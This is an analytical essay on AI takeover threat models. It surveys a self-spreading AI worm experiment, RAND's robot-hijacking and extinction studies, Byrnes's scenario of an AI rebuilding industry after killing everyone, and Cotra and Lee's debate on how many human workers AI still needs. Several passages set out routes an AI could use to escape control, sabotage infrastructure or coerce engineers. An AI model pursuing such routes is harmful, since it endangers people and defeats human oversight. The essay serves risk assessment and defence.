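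The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines in 15 seven-day experiments. On average it copied itself to 20.4 of them, or about 62 per cent, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training data ended. In *Import AI 467*, Clark puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37 per cent. The worm could spread to a larger share of machines than that because new copies kept trying machines that earlier copies had failed to infect.

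The researchers had deliberately made the network vulnerable and had not tried to hide the worm. Separating networks and fixing known weaknesses would still stop it from spreading. The model was also small enough to run on one powerful chip. The strongest models need many chips, so a worm of this kind could not simply carry one of them from office to office.

At least for small models, the prototype weakens the argument that people could stop a rogue AI by shutting down a few data centres. They might have to clean thousands of computers, and one they missed could restart the infection. But every copy would run on hardware and electricity that people supply.

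### RAND's warning about robots

Most machines an AI could hijack today do one job. Machines that walk and have useful hands would give it many more options. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots could be one software update away from hostile control. They count self-driving cars and drones as robots. They argue that many robots may share the same flaw, so an attacker who found it could command all of them. The attacker might be a criminal group, a hostile state or a misaligned AI.

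They imagine, for example, an attack on the neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area. Other vehicles block the highways to keep out emergency services, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work nearby, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Repairs might be slow, because robots would have taken over much of the repair work and few people would still know how to do it.

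A software update could block the roads, but somebody would still have to make or steal the explosives and load them onto the vehicles, unless robots did that too. The worst version of the attack therefore depends on robots that can handle unfamiliar objects, which are still rare and clumsy. Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

They propose three kinds of remedy:

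- **Specialised design.** Each robot would have only the strength, sensors and computing power that its job requires. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid.
- **Security rules.** Robots might accept new software only while plugged into an approved charging station, and radio commands only from authorised controllers. They would also need a way to shut down safely.
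- **Bans.** Civilian robots could not carry weapons. In some sensitive places, the law might also forbid robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough computing power to run a human-level AI on board.

The charging-station rule would make it harder to hijack robots over the air, but it wouldn't stop a malicious update from the manufacturer. An AI that wrote the manufacturer's software could insert a flaw, which every robot would install the next time it charged. A channel for emergency commands could also become a target. Specialised design offers better protection because a software update can't add hardware, such as arms on a vacuum cleaner.

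It also makes humanoid robots less attractive to buyers, who want one machine that can do many jobs. Vermeer and colleagues admit that almost any broad restriction would have an economic cost, and that inspectors would struggle to check so many machines. They want governments to start now, while the industry is young and designs are still cheap to change.

### Noah Smith's change of mind

In 2023 Noah Smith argued that language models could not destroy humanity, because they could only talk to people. He changed his mind in 2026. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he writes that he had overlooked how well the models would learn to write code, a skill that lets them act on anything that runs on software.

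Smith still thinks robot armies are a distant danger. He considers robotics too rudimentary for an AI to run its own supply chain, and expects AI to need people for physical work for years. He worries more about machines already in use.

Smith's first example is farming. Nearly all farm and food-processing machinery in rich countries now uses software, and he expects AI to write all of it soon. An AI could then disable the machines with a malicious update, or break in and wipe their programs. He thinks people would begin to starve within a few weeks. He also fears that too few programmers would be left to repair the damage, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which people who had coded with AI help scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz about what they had just done.

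The timing seems too pessimistic if only tractors and harvesters fail. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts the world's cereal stocks at roughly 30 per cent of a year's use, or more than three months' supply, and people could also eat grain meant for animals. Older tractors would keep working. A failure in the mills and warehouses, or one that lasted through a harvest, would cause hunger much sooner. But an AI that still relied on power engineers would starve them along with everyone else.

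Smith's own reason for doubt is that no company has a monopoly on AI, so if the model that writes tractor software turned against people, they could probably ask another model to fix it. He acknowledges that this might not work if the AIs worked together or the rogue AI locked people out of the machines.

This argument is strong when only the software is damaged. Even then, a rival AI might write the new program in an hour, but mechanics might need weeks to install it on machines that no longer accept updates. The argument is weaker when the software has broken the hardware, as Stuxnet did, because a rival AI can't replace a motor without parts and somebody to fit them.

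Smith's greatest fear concerns automated laboratories. He imagines a human terrorist who removes an AI's safeguards and uses it to take over virology laboratories around the world, which then make and release deadly viruses. Fixing the laboratories' software afterwards would not stop the viruses already released. A misaligned AI might attempt the same thing without a terrorist, though it would need a reason to kill the people it relied on.

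Smith doesn't know whether the attack is possible. He quotes a chatbot's reply that automation does not remove the need to test new viruses by experiment. In many laboratories, staff also still handle the samples. But Smith expects competition to push them out, because a fully automated laboratory would be more productive.

### Destroying things and keeping them running

Destruction needs far fewer machines than production does. An attacker can black out a city by breaking a few parts of its power system, while the people who run the system have to maintain all of it. The attacker's machines also need to work for only a few hours, and they can be wrecked in the process.

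Using hijacked machines to threaten people is harder than a single act of sabotage, because the AI has to keep its access after the victims know about it. Stuxnet did its damage while nobody suspected it. An AI that threatened to cut off a city's water would give the operators a chance to take the pumps off computer control and run them by hand. The threat would be more likely to work if the machines had no manual controls, or if the AI had hidden in so many of them that nobody could be sure of finding every copy. The AI might also make its demands through a person, as a criminal gang would, so that the victims didn't know they were dealing with an AI.

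Running an economy is much harder, because nearly all of today's machines rely on people to repair them. Grid software can open a breaker but can't replace a burnt-out transformer. A driverless lorry could deliver a new one but can't lift it into place or change its own tyres. An AI could seize every connected vehicle and power station in a country and still depend on the mechanics and engineers who maintain them.

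Suppose an AI hijacks a million vehicles, and 1 per cent of those still working break down each week with nobody to mend them:

- After one week, 990,000 still work.
- After one year, 1,000,000 × 0.99^52 = about 593,000 still work.
- After five years, 1,000,000 × 0.99^260 = about 73,000 still work.

The breakdown rate is invented, and real vehicles would also run out of fuel or charge. At this rate, breakdowns would hardly matter in a week-long attack but would ruin a plan that had to work for five years. Hijacking more vehicles would only delay the decline. To stop it, the AI would need machines to repair the vehicles and one another, and machines to make spare parts.

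If people built such machines for their own use, a hijacker could seize what it needed to maintain an economy as well as to attack one. Until then, an AI could use hijacked machines to threaten people into making repairs. It might tell power engineers that their families would lose heat and water if they stopped work. But the engineers would still have physical access to the equipment, and could disconnect the machines that the AI was using to threaten them.

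## If everyone died: could the machines keep themselves running?

An AI could kill engineers to stop them from disconnecting its machines, but it would then survive only if the machines could build and repair one another faster than they broke down.

### Why killing everyone might be suicide

The research group AI Impacts argues that killing everyone at once, as in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, would probably doom the AI too. It would lose the people who keep the power on and the people who make its chips. The group estimates that chips wear out after about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Each step depends on a few companies in different parts of the world. Much of what their engineers know comes from apprenticeship and practice, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

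An AI might work out how to do all this itself, but it couldn't be sure its plans would work until it tried them. Good robot hands would help, but dexterity alone isn't enough to make a chip. If the AI killed everyone first, its survival would depend on skills it had never tested.

AI Impacts considers two ways around this problem. The AI could practise first, but making chips or running its own power grid would be much easier to notice than lying about its goals. Or it could force or persuade the experts to keep working until it had learned their skills. But it would need the cooperation of every group of specialists in the supply chain, across many countries, which is harder than winning over a few people it chose.

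The first of these obstacles may be weaker than it looks, because people who welcome robots may not be alarmed by the practice. A company that sold robot-run data centres would test many of the necessary skills in public. An AI could also learn manual skills openly. In *Import AI 480*, Clark describes Tactus, a Meta glove that records how a hand moves and how hard the fingertips press. He imagines a rogue AI paying people to wear such gloves so that it could direct their work while collecting data. To the wearers, this would look like any other job recording data for robots.

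The suicide argument also assumes that the AI has long-term goals and therefore wants to survive. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without such goals might not care about surviving, but thinks it would also have less reason to seize power. A reader objected that the essay misses obvious partial solutions because it never considers how an AI would try to solve these problems.

### One AI, a solar panel and two robots

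Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives two answers to the suicide argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). The cautious answer is that an AI could gain power, wait a few decades while the world built more chips and robots, and only then kill everyone. But Byrnes himself believes that an AI could kill everyone after very little preparation and rebuild by itself.

He explained how in an online exchange in 2025. Suppose everyone drops dead at once, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and controls two teleoperated robots, meaning robots whose movements it directs from a distance. It could then proceed roughly as follows:

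1. The robots search nearby houses for chips and solar panels. Each chip they connect to a panel can run another copy of the AI.
2. They build more robots from scavenged parts, and repair one another.
3. They break into data centres, where Byrnes expects them to find hundreds of millions more chips.
4. When there are enough of them, they begin making new chips.

The robots wouldn't have to be very good. Byrnes points out that students have built a $20,000 teleoperated robot that has no fingers but can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. He grants that the AI would need a long time to reach the last step, but it could take that time because nobody would be left to stop it.

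Byrnes also thinks an AI could make chips much more simply than people do. Chip companies have arranged their supply chains to keep costs down, even if that makes them complicated. The most advanced factories print patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only one company in the world sells. An electron beam can draw even finer patterns, and Byrnes says the equipment is far easier to build. It is also far too slow for mass production, so no company would fill square kilometres of warehouses with millions of these machines, but an AI with no competitors could.

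But drawing the pattern is only one stage of making a chip. The AI would still need very pure silicon, special gases, vacuum pumps and equipment for adding and removing thin layers of material. Cruder chips would make all of this easier, but the AI would then need a large workforce to build and tend millions of slow machines. If it started with two robots, it would have to make a great many more before it could replace its first worn-out chip.

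Byrnes's example also depends on how much computing power a capable AI needs. He expects a future kind of AI, quite unlike today's language models, to match a human while running on about one gaming chip. This is a guess based on his views about how the brain works, and nobody has built such an AI.

How the rebuilding would begin depends heavily on how many chips the AI needs. A gaming chip uses roughly 300 watts, and a large rooftop panel might supply an average of 60 watts over a day and night. An AI running on one chip would therefore need about five panels, which would fit on one roof. If it needed 10,000 chips, it would need about 50,000 panels just to run them at full speed. Byrnes acknowledges that the rebuilding might stall if directing each robot took 10,000 good chips, though he doesn't expect this.

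The number of chips needed may fall quickly. If it fell as fast as Epoch AI found AI prices falling, it would drop from 10,000 to one in under four years. It would probably take longer, because cheaper chips account for part of the fall in prices.

### What the solar panel settled

Byrnes invented the example to answer a commenter, Noosphere89, who thought that robots and solar-powered chips would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry. Noosphere89 guessed that unless AIs had automated the economy first, they would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, because they would have very little computing power and people had already used up the most accessible resources. But much of the mined metal is still in buildings and cars, where robots could get it more easily than from a mine.

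When Byrnes asked what exactly would break in weeks or months, Noosphere89 said the power supply. He expected grids to collapse within days and the AI to lose all electricity within two weeks. His evidence was two Reddit comments, one of them from a forum on surviving a zombie outbreak. The claim is still plausible, because many power stations need regular fuel deliveries and operators must constantly match supply to demand.

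But Byrnes had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. He admitted using it would take some work, because home solar systems where he lives shut down when the grid does. A skilled electrical engineer could get around this with wires, car batteries and the electronics already attached to the panels, so he thought an AI of von Neumann's ability could too.

Noosphere89 had not realised that the AI was assumed to be independent of the grid. Given that assumption, he agreed that it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly. This large concession applied only to an AI that could start on one chip. He had already said that he expected the first AI capable of transforming the world to need more computing power than Byrnes expected. He also thought that if superintelligent AIs could ever support themselves on personal computers, people would already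 have lost control.

They still disagreed about how much an AI would have to prepare before it attacked. Noosphere89 thought it would first have to automate much of the economy, which would give people time to strengthen their controls on AI. Byrnes thought it would need only one solar-powered chip and one robot that could build others, and that many such chips and robots would probably be scattered around the world anyway.

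### How long two robots would take

Suppose the AI needs a million robots before it can run a chip industry. The figure is invented, but the time required depends less on it than on how fast the robots multiply:

- 2 × 2^19 = 1,048,576, so two robots need about 19 doublings.
- At two doublings a year, this takes 9.5 years.
- At one doubling a year, it takes 19 years.

Starting with 1,000 robots would cut the number of doublings to about ten, and the time to five or ten years. An AI could therefore save several years by waiting until there were more robots to seize.

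These figures assume that no robot breaks beyond repair. Suppose the robots build enough copies each year to double their number, but 30 per cent of the total then break beyond repair. The population grows by only 40 per cent a year and takes 39 years to reach a million. If half break, there are still only two robots at the end of each year.

The result depends first on whether a robot can build more than one working replacement before it wears out. Nobody has shown that general-purpose robots can do this with scavenged parts. One sceptic suspected that robots made from old car parts would be clumsier and less reliable than their makers, and that the work would wear out the originals. If each generation worked at 95 per cent of the previous one's speed, the 19th generation of copies would work at only 38 per cent of the first robot's speed. But an AI might improve the design as it learned,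 and it could begin with good motors from factories and warehouses.

### Whether the chips and panels would last

The robots also need working chips until they can make new ones, and people disagree about how long chips last. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* cites an anonymous AI architect at Google who gives them one to three years under heavy use and five at most. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the claim to a social media post that quoted what looks like a paid interview. He suspects that people who earn hundreds of dollars an hour for such interviews have a reason to sound more certain than they are.

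Better evidence comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 graphics chips, but people have drawn very different conclusions from it. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI might automate the economy, puts the chips' average life before failure at about 2.8 years and assumes a failure rate of about 30 per cent a year. Goedecke looks only at the chips nearest the cold air supply. More than 95 per cent of these were still working after three years, and more than 90 per cent of those in the best positions lasted six. That is a failure rate of about 2 per cent a year.

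The well-cooled chips probably match Byrnes's scenario more closely, because he expects an AI that couldn't replace its chips to keep them cool and free of dust. It could also leave most of them switched off until it needed them. Byrnes cites reports that graphics chips can last for decades, but the large AI data centres are too new for anyone to know whether their chips will last that long.

Companies often retire chips that still work because newer ones do more with the same electricity. An AI that was short of chips could keep using the old ones. Fortune (2025) cites an analysts' note saying that better software had made Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chip two to three times as fast as it originally was, and that a larger number of older chips can often do the work of the newest.

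Suppose the AI can reach 100 million chips. The table uses the two failure rates from Titan.

| Chips failing each year | Still working after 9.5 years | Still working after 19 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 83 million | 68 million |
| 30 per cent | 3.4 million | 114,000 |

If one chip can direct one robot, the AI has enough chips for a million robots in three of the four cases, and runs short only if its chips fail quickly and its robots multiply slowly. But if each robot needs 10,000 chips, the AI has enough for only 8,300 robots even in the best case. The number of chips each robot needs therefore matters more than how long the chips last, provided the robots can multiply at all.

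Solar panels are less of a problem. Researchers who tested panels after 30 to 35 years outdoors found that most still gave more than 80 per cent of their original power. Others studied a badly deteriorated group in a Mediterranean climate and found that the panels had lost between a third and 70 per cent of their power in 15 years. The quality of the materials explains much of the difference, and an AI with a whole city to search could pick the good ones. The car batteries would probably fail first, since they usually last only a few years, and without them the AI might have to stop running at night.

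### A self-growing industry on the Moon

An AI that wanted to make chips would need an industry, not just two robots with a pile of scrap. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) estimated the least equipment people would have to land on the Moon to start an industry that could grow without further help from Earth. The team worked at NASA's Kennedy Space Center and first published the study in 2012.

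The first set of machines weighs about 7.7 tonnes. It has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar cell maker, eight 3D printers and three robots with hands, which people on Earth control at first. This set is too simple to copy itself, so it builds a cruder set out of poor alloys, about two and a half times as heavy, which then builds something better. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting with machines from the 1700s and working forward to the 2000s in a few decades.

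| Generation | What the lunar industry makes | Where its electronics come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Earth, inside finished machines |
| 2 | Plastics, rubber, the simplest electronic parts | Mostly Earth |
| 3 | More chemicals, simple fabrics, circuit boards | The Moon, except for the chips |
| 4 | Advanced materials, machines for making chips | The Moon, except for the chips |
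| 5 | Chips and complete robots | Almost all from the Moon |
| 6 | Everything it needs | The Moon |

In the slower version of the plan, people land 12 tonnes of equipment in total, and the industry grows to 156 tonnes of machines and 60 humanoid robots. In the faster version, they land 41 tonnes, and the industry grows to as much as 40,000 tonnes of machines and 100,000 robots. Going from three robots to 100,000 takes about 15 doublings. Over the plan's roughly 20 years, that is a little slower than one doubling a year, even though Earth supplies the first robots.

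The slower version stays at around 100 tonnes for several generations before it grows rapidly. A 1980 NASA study estimated the same weight for a factory that could nearly copy itself. If these estimates are right, an industry that could almost sustain itself would weigh far more than two robots but no more than the contents of a modest factory.

Metzger and colleagues found that the plan depends on how long the machines take to make their own weight in new ones. At the speed of the commercial 3D printers of the time, each generation might have had to work for ten years, and the researchers expected machines to fail within that period. Faster methods, such as casting parts in moulds, would cut this to about two years. Small changes also compound over six generations. When the researchers assumed the machines had solar power 40 per cent of the time instead of 70, the industry's growth fell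 by more than a factor of ten.

An AI left alone on Earth would have the advantage over the lunar machines of air, water, roads, refined metal and workshops full of tools. It could take chips from the empty cities, as the lunar machines get theirs from Earth in the study. But the cities would hold only what was there when everyone died, while Earth can keep sending new chips and has engineers to solve problems.

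The software may be less of an obstacle than Metzger and colleagues supposed. They thought the lunar industry would eventually need robots about as intelligent as a mouse, which they expected by 2030. Clark thinks AI has already passed that point and is approaching human level. Metzger and colleagues were probably more optimistic about the machinery, most of which nobody has run on the Moon. They call their assessment very rough and leave out the cost of developing the technology. Their study is therefore some evidence that a starter industry might weigh tonnes rather than millions of tonnes, but weaker evidence that humans or AI could get one to work.

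### RAND's extinction study

Byrnes's thought experiment begins with everyone already dead. In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines how an AI could bring that about. Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's paper on robots, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and two colleagues set out to test a sceptical hypothesis. They proposed that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They studied three routes:

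- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. The explosions would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all farmland.
- **Disease.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of diseases could come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to find communities that had isolated themselves. RAND could not rule this route out.
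- **Climate change.** Carbon dioxide alone would not be enough. Some industrial gases trap far more heat, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. RAND accepted that this could cause extinction, but it was unclear how AI would contribute.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the four things RAND thinks an AI would need to do so: the aim of causing extinction, control of key cyber-physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of these would fail. He concludes that extinction is possible but would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident. Somebody might, however, unintentionally create an AI with all four.

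The ability to run without human maintainers matters most if the AI attacks with disease. It would have to hunt for the last survivors while losing the infrastructure it relies on today, which "would almost certainly shut down", according to a report quoted in The Sociable. To do anything physical at that point, it would need either human helpers or robots that can do many kinds of work.

Survivors would also make Byrnes's scenario harder. His two robots are alone on the street, but survivors of the attack would want the same solar panels and would have good reason to smash the robots. They might never find the robots, though, because if 800,000 people were spread evenly over the land outside Antarctica, each would have about 170 square kilometres.

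### Taking control first and killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on these dangers, replied to RAND the following month. It objected that RAND had considered only three methods and that a superintelligence might think of others. One reader answered that the Observatory should have given an example.

Its stronger objection was that conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI could likewise take control by showing enough force, with help from propaganda and hired workers. It could then kill people however and whenever it liked.

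This also changes the suicide argument. An AI that already ruled would not have to hide its practice at making chips or running power stations. It could order people to build the robots, teach them the work and stand by while the robots tried it. It could then wait until the machines had run for years without help before killing everyone. Its dependence on people would protect them only until those tests succeeded.

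But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had invaded four days earlier and was threatening to bomb another city. An AI without soldiers or robots would need another way to frighten people into obeying and to keep them working afterwards. When Dutch railway workers went on strike against the occupation in September 1944, the Germans brought in their own railwaymen to run the trains they needed. An AI that still depended on people would have had no workers of its own to replace the strikers.

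## How many people AI still needs: Cotra and Lee

To survive a strike, an AI would need enough loyal workers to do the strikers' jobs. The more of the work machines already do, the fewer workers it would need. Ajeya Cotra wants somebody to count the people AI systems still need and track how fast the number falls. In June 2026 she and Timothy B. Lee debated how soon it could reach zero, and their answers differed by decades.

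### What counts as self-sufficient

Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in January 2026 because she thought people had watered down the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). As an example, she told the careers charity 80,000 Hours about a conference in New York where about seven of ten panellists predicted that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything humans can. Eight of the ten then predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When she pressed some of them on this, they switched to a milder meaning of AGI.

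Self-sufficiency is harder to define loosely, because the AIs would have to keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human had died. Cotra's definition also covers the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain that industry.

To stay switched on, the AIs would have to repair power stations and buildings as they wore out. For a while they could run more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their software more efficient. After that they would need new chips, so robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers and put up buildings for the finished computers. Eventually the AIs would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out, and protect their equipment from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra thinks this would require scientific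 knowledge far beyond today's. Machines that could run today's factories for 20 years but could not find a substitute for a mineral that ran out would not meet her standard.

Even so, she wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Before then, she expects a period when robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and nobody is sure whether those jobs are essential.

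### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, Cotra defined three milestones that any industry might pass as machines take over its work.

An industry reaches adequacy when its machines can produce some output without people, however slowly. Farming has not reached it. Tractors and harvesters have raised yields enormously, but if nobody could do farm work, the machines would stand idle and people would starve. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and may already have reached it. Nobody would notice at the time, because no company would hand its research to AI agents that could barely do it.

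An industry reaches parity when losing its AIs would slow it more than losing its people would. Suppose a laboratory's progress would fall by 60 per cent without its researchers and by 70 per cent without its AI systems. The laboratory has passed parity, although its researchers are still very useful. The two figures don't have to add up to 100, because people and machines make each other more productive.

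At supremacy, output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached this stage. A computer playing alone wins more games per dollar than one with a human partner, because the partner can at best agree to every move the computer chooses.

Cotra applies this scale to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole AI supply chain. Adequacy in AI production is roughly bare self-sufficiency. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. AI systems that good could probably learn physical skills from much less data than today's systems need. The main remaining delay in AI production would then be the time companies took to install AI in enough places and make enough actuators for it to use.

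She gave 80,000 Hours a similar timetable. AI that beats every human expert at remote work will probably arrive in the early 2030s, and it could use human labour to build robots for itself. Within a year or two, those robots might do everything needed to make more AI. By the time AI production reached supremacy, every country would rely on automated armed forces, and she thinks AI systems could then take over easily.

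As the tractors show, machines can do nearly all the work in an industry and still be unable to do any of it without people. This is a good reason not to judge AI's independence by its usefulness.

### Ten years or fifty

In their debate, Cotra still thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty. His median estimate was fifty years, and he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never come.

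Lee's main reason is his experience with Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour. Six years earlier, he had gone to a university campus to see them. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company is far bigger now, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee couldn't say exactly why, though he suspected thin profits, repairs and the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable. Even after somebody builds a humanoid prototype with all of a person's physical abilities, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years to build 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

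Cotra expects the AI industry to automate its work faster than the lunch delivery industry will. In her January post, she doubted that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and they could take over the work of suppliers that lagged behind.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that both sides can also appeal to economic history. Radio, television and computers never lifted growth in the richest countries much above 2 per cent a year, so perhaps AI won't either. But growth has sped up in the past, from well below 1 per cent a year before the Industrial Revolution. Neither precedent helps much in predicting how soon a robot could mend a power line.

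### Hands and brains

Factories already make tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but most of these robots can't do much useful work. Cotra thinks this is mainly because their software isn't good enough, which was also the main problem with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make many existing robots useful without changing their bodies.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too, especially their hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, though it looks impressive. Picking up something fragile is harder because the robot has to apply exactly the right force. Human hands have many touch sensors that help with this. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record the signals a robot would need to learn from. Others reply that robots needn't feel things as humans do.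 Self-driving cars make up for the limits of their cameras with lidar and radar, and a robot hand might combine a pressure sensor with infrared.

Engineers also seem divided. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) note that the company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Tesla, however, has put roughly 50 actuators in each hand of its latest Optimus robot, presumably because it thinks a simple gripper isn't enough.

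Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. This considerably weakens his point about hands. Cotra asked whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining obstacle is cost, which usually falls as production grows.

### Repair

Lee's doubts about durability are harder to answer. He described a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week, the robot won't pay for itself, however good its software is.

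Repairs also take labour. Suppose each robot needs one day of a mechanic's time every week. A mechanic who works five days a week can look after five robots, so 30 million robots would need 6 million mechanics. If each robot needed that day only once a year, a mechanic could look after about 250, and 120,000 mechanics would be enough. Robots might repair each other, but somebody would first have to build robots that can do this.

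Cotra asked Lee whether, once everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough, he would extrapolate from yearly doublings in production, as people do with solar panels. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows. Reliability is less predictable. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99 per cent of cases, but forecasting when it would reach 99.99 per cent proved very hard.

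Lee also wondered whether steel and plastic could ever match a body that repairs itself. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but nobody can build one that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. Cotra replied that AI might skip humanoid robots. A superintelligent AI could instead direct people and robots in laboratories until they produced small, partly biological machines that copied themselves. Lee thought this might take decades. This part of their argument, like Yudkowsky's scenario, depends on how much experimentation a superintelligence would need.

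### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving their machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Nobody has written down much of what the workers know. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

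Cotra had two answers. Companies will train AI on this know-how because automating the work makes money. AI may also become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The second answer is weaker if everyone is already dead, because the AI would have to learn before its chips wore out.

Lee doubted that automating a chip plant would be hugely profitable. He expected machines already did most of the routine work and people mainly fixed the machines. Collier and Cotra replied that AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and that America lacks trained workers for new plants. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but suggested that the real bottleneck might be the difficulty of moving tacit knowledge to America. But this helps Cotra's case, because companies would pay a great deal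 for an AI that had that knowledge.

Chip plants are the easy case for Cotra, though, because so much money depends on them. Collier asked about the thousands of components further up the supply chain, where the incentive to automate is smaller. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that work. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time through very broad training. Physical work may follow the same pattern, but language models had the Internet to learn from, while robotics companies are still paying people to record their household chores for training data.

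### Somebody has to be in Chile

Some of the remaining work is simple but far away. Lee's examples were climbing telephone poles to replace cables, moving through crawl spaces to connect them, and logging. If the supply chain depends on a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots can't.

Lee expects most automation to come from specialised machines working alongside people. A robot arm bolted to the floor can do 90 per cent of a task, and having a person bring it a box of parts is cheaper than giving it legs. Companies would automate 95 to 99 per cent of each job, hire people for the rest, and expand. If 30 million people did the work at first, this would leave between 300,000 and 1.5 million. Producing ten times as much would then take 3 million to 15 million. Machines would have to do 99.997 per cent of the work to reduce 30 million workers to 1,000 with no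 expansion.

Cotra asked about a weaker milestone, in which perhaps 1,000 people without special training could keep an AI population going if they wore cameras and earpieces and followed the AI's instructions. Lee thought an AI might be able to run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply, but that it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra said she was imagining millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the remaining work. Lee still thought that was far too few people, though he didn't know whether it would take millions or hundreds of millions.

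The AI could use a taxi driver in place of a trained technician by supplying the missing knowledge through an earpiece, but the driver could still only be in one place at a time. Teleoperated robots would get around this limit in a sense, since a person in an office could control a robot in Chile in the morning and another in Virginia in the afternoon.

### Why Cotra wants a headcount

Cotra would like somebody to map the AI supply chain, record what people and robots do at each step, and track the number of people needed over time. Nobody has done this research, but she guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current AI population, and Lee agreed.

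Counting the people AI needs will be difficult because it shares most of its suppliers with everyone else. Data centres may use only a small fraction of a mine's copper, but the mine would need a larger fraction of its miners to keep running. The miners also need food, roads and doctors. The number also depends on how long the AI has to last. To get through a week, it mainly needs people to keep the power stations and data centres going. It could do without new chips for several years.

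Cotra says that for somebody worried about a takeover, it really matters whether AI needs a million people or 1,000. If AI needs only thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep it running. An AI that needs 30 million people could not recruit them in secret. At the invented rates used earlier for recruiting people to break the law, it would have to send about 1.8 trillion messages, or more than 200 for every person alive. It would instead have to leave the ordinary economy running, or rule through governments that could keep people at work.

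This suggests that an AI can hold out (stay in operation while others try to stop it) when it can count on at least as many people as it needs, with the right skills and in the right places. The people it can count on are those who would keep working during such a conflict out of loyalty, for money, out of fear, or because they don't know what is going on.

The AI has to pass this test for each kind of work at each site, so a surplus in one place doesn't make up for a shortage in another. Suppose it needs 500 technicians at a chip plant, 300 engineers on the power grid and 200 miners. If only 100 of the engineers stay at work, 5,000 followers in a distant city can't replace the other 200 unless enough of them can travel there and do the engineers' jobs.

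Automation lowers the number of people the AI needs, but only if the AI controls the machines. A robot that its owner can switch off is no more dependable than a worker who can go on strike. The number of people the AI can count on can change much faster than the number it needs. It could jump if the AI gained control of a police force, and collapse if the public learned what the AI was doing.

### Fifteen halvings

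Starting from 30 million people, which is one reading of "tens of millions", the number has to halve about 15 times to reach 1,000:

- 30,000,000 ÷ 2^15 = about 916 people.
- At one halving every two years, this takes 30 years.
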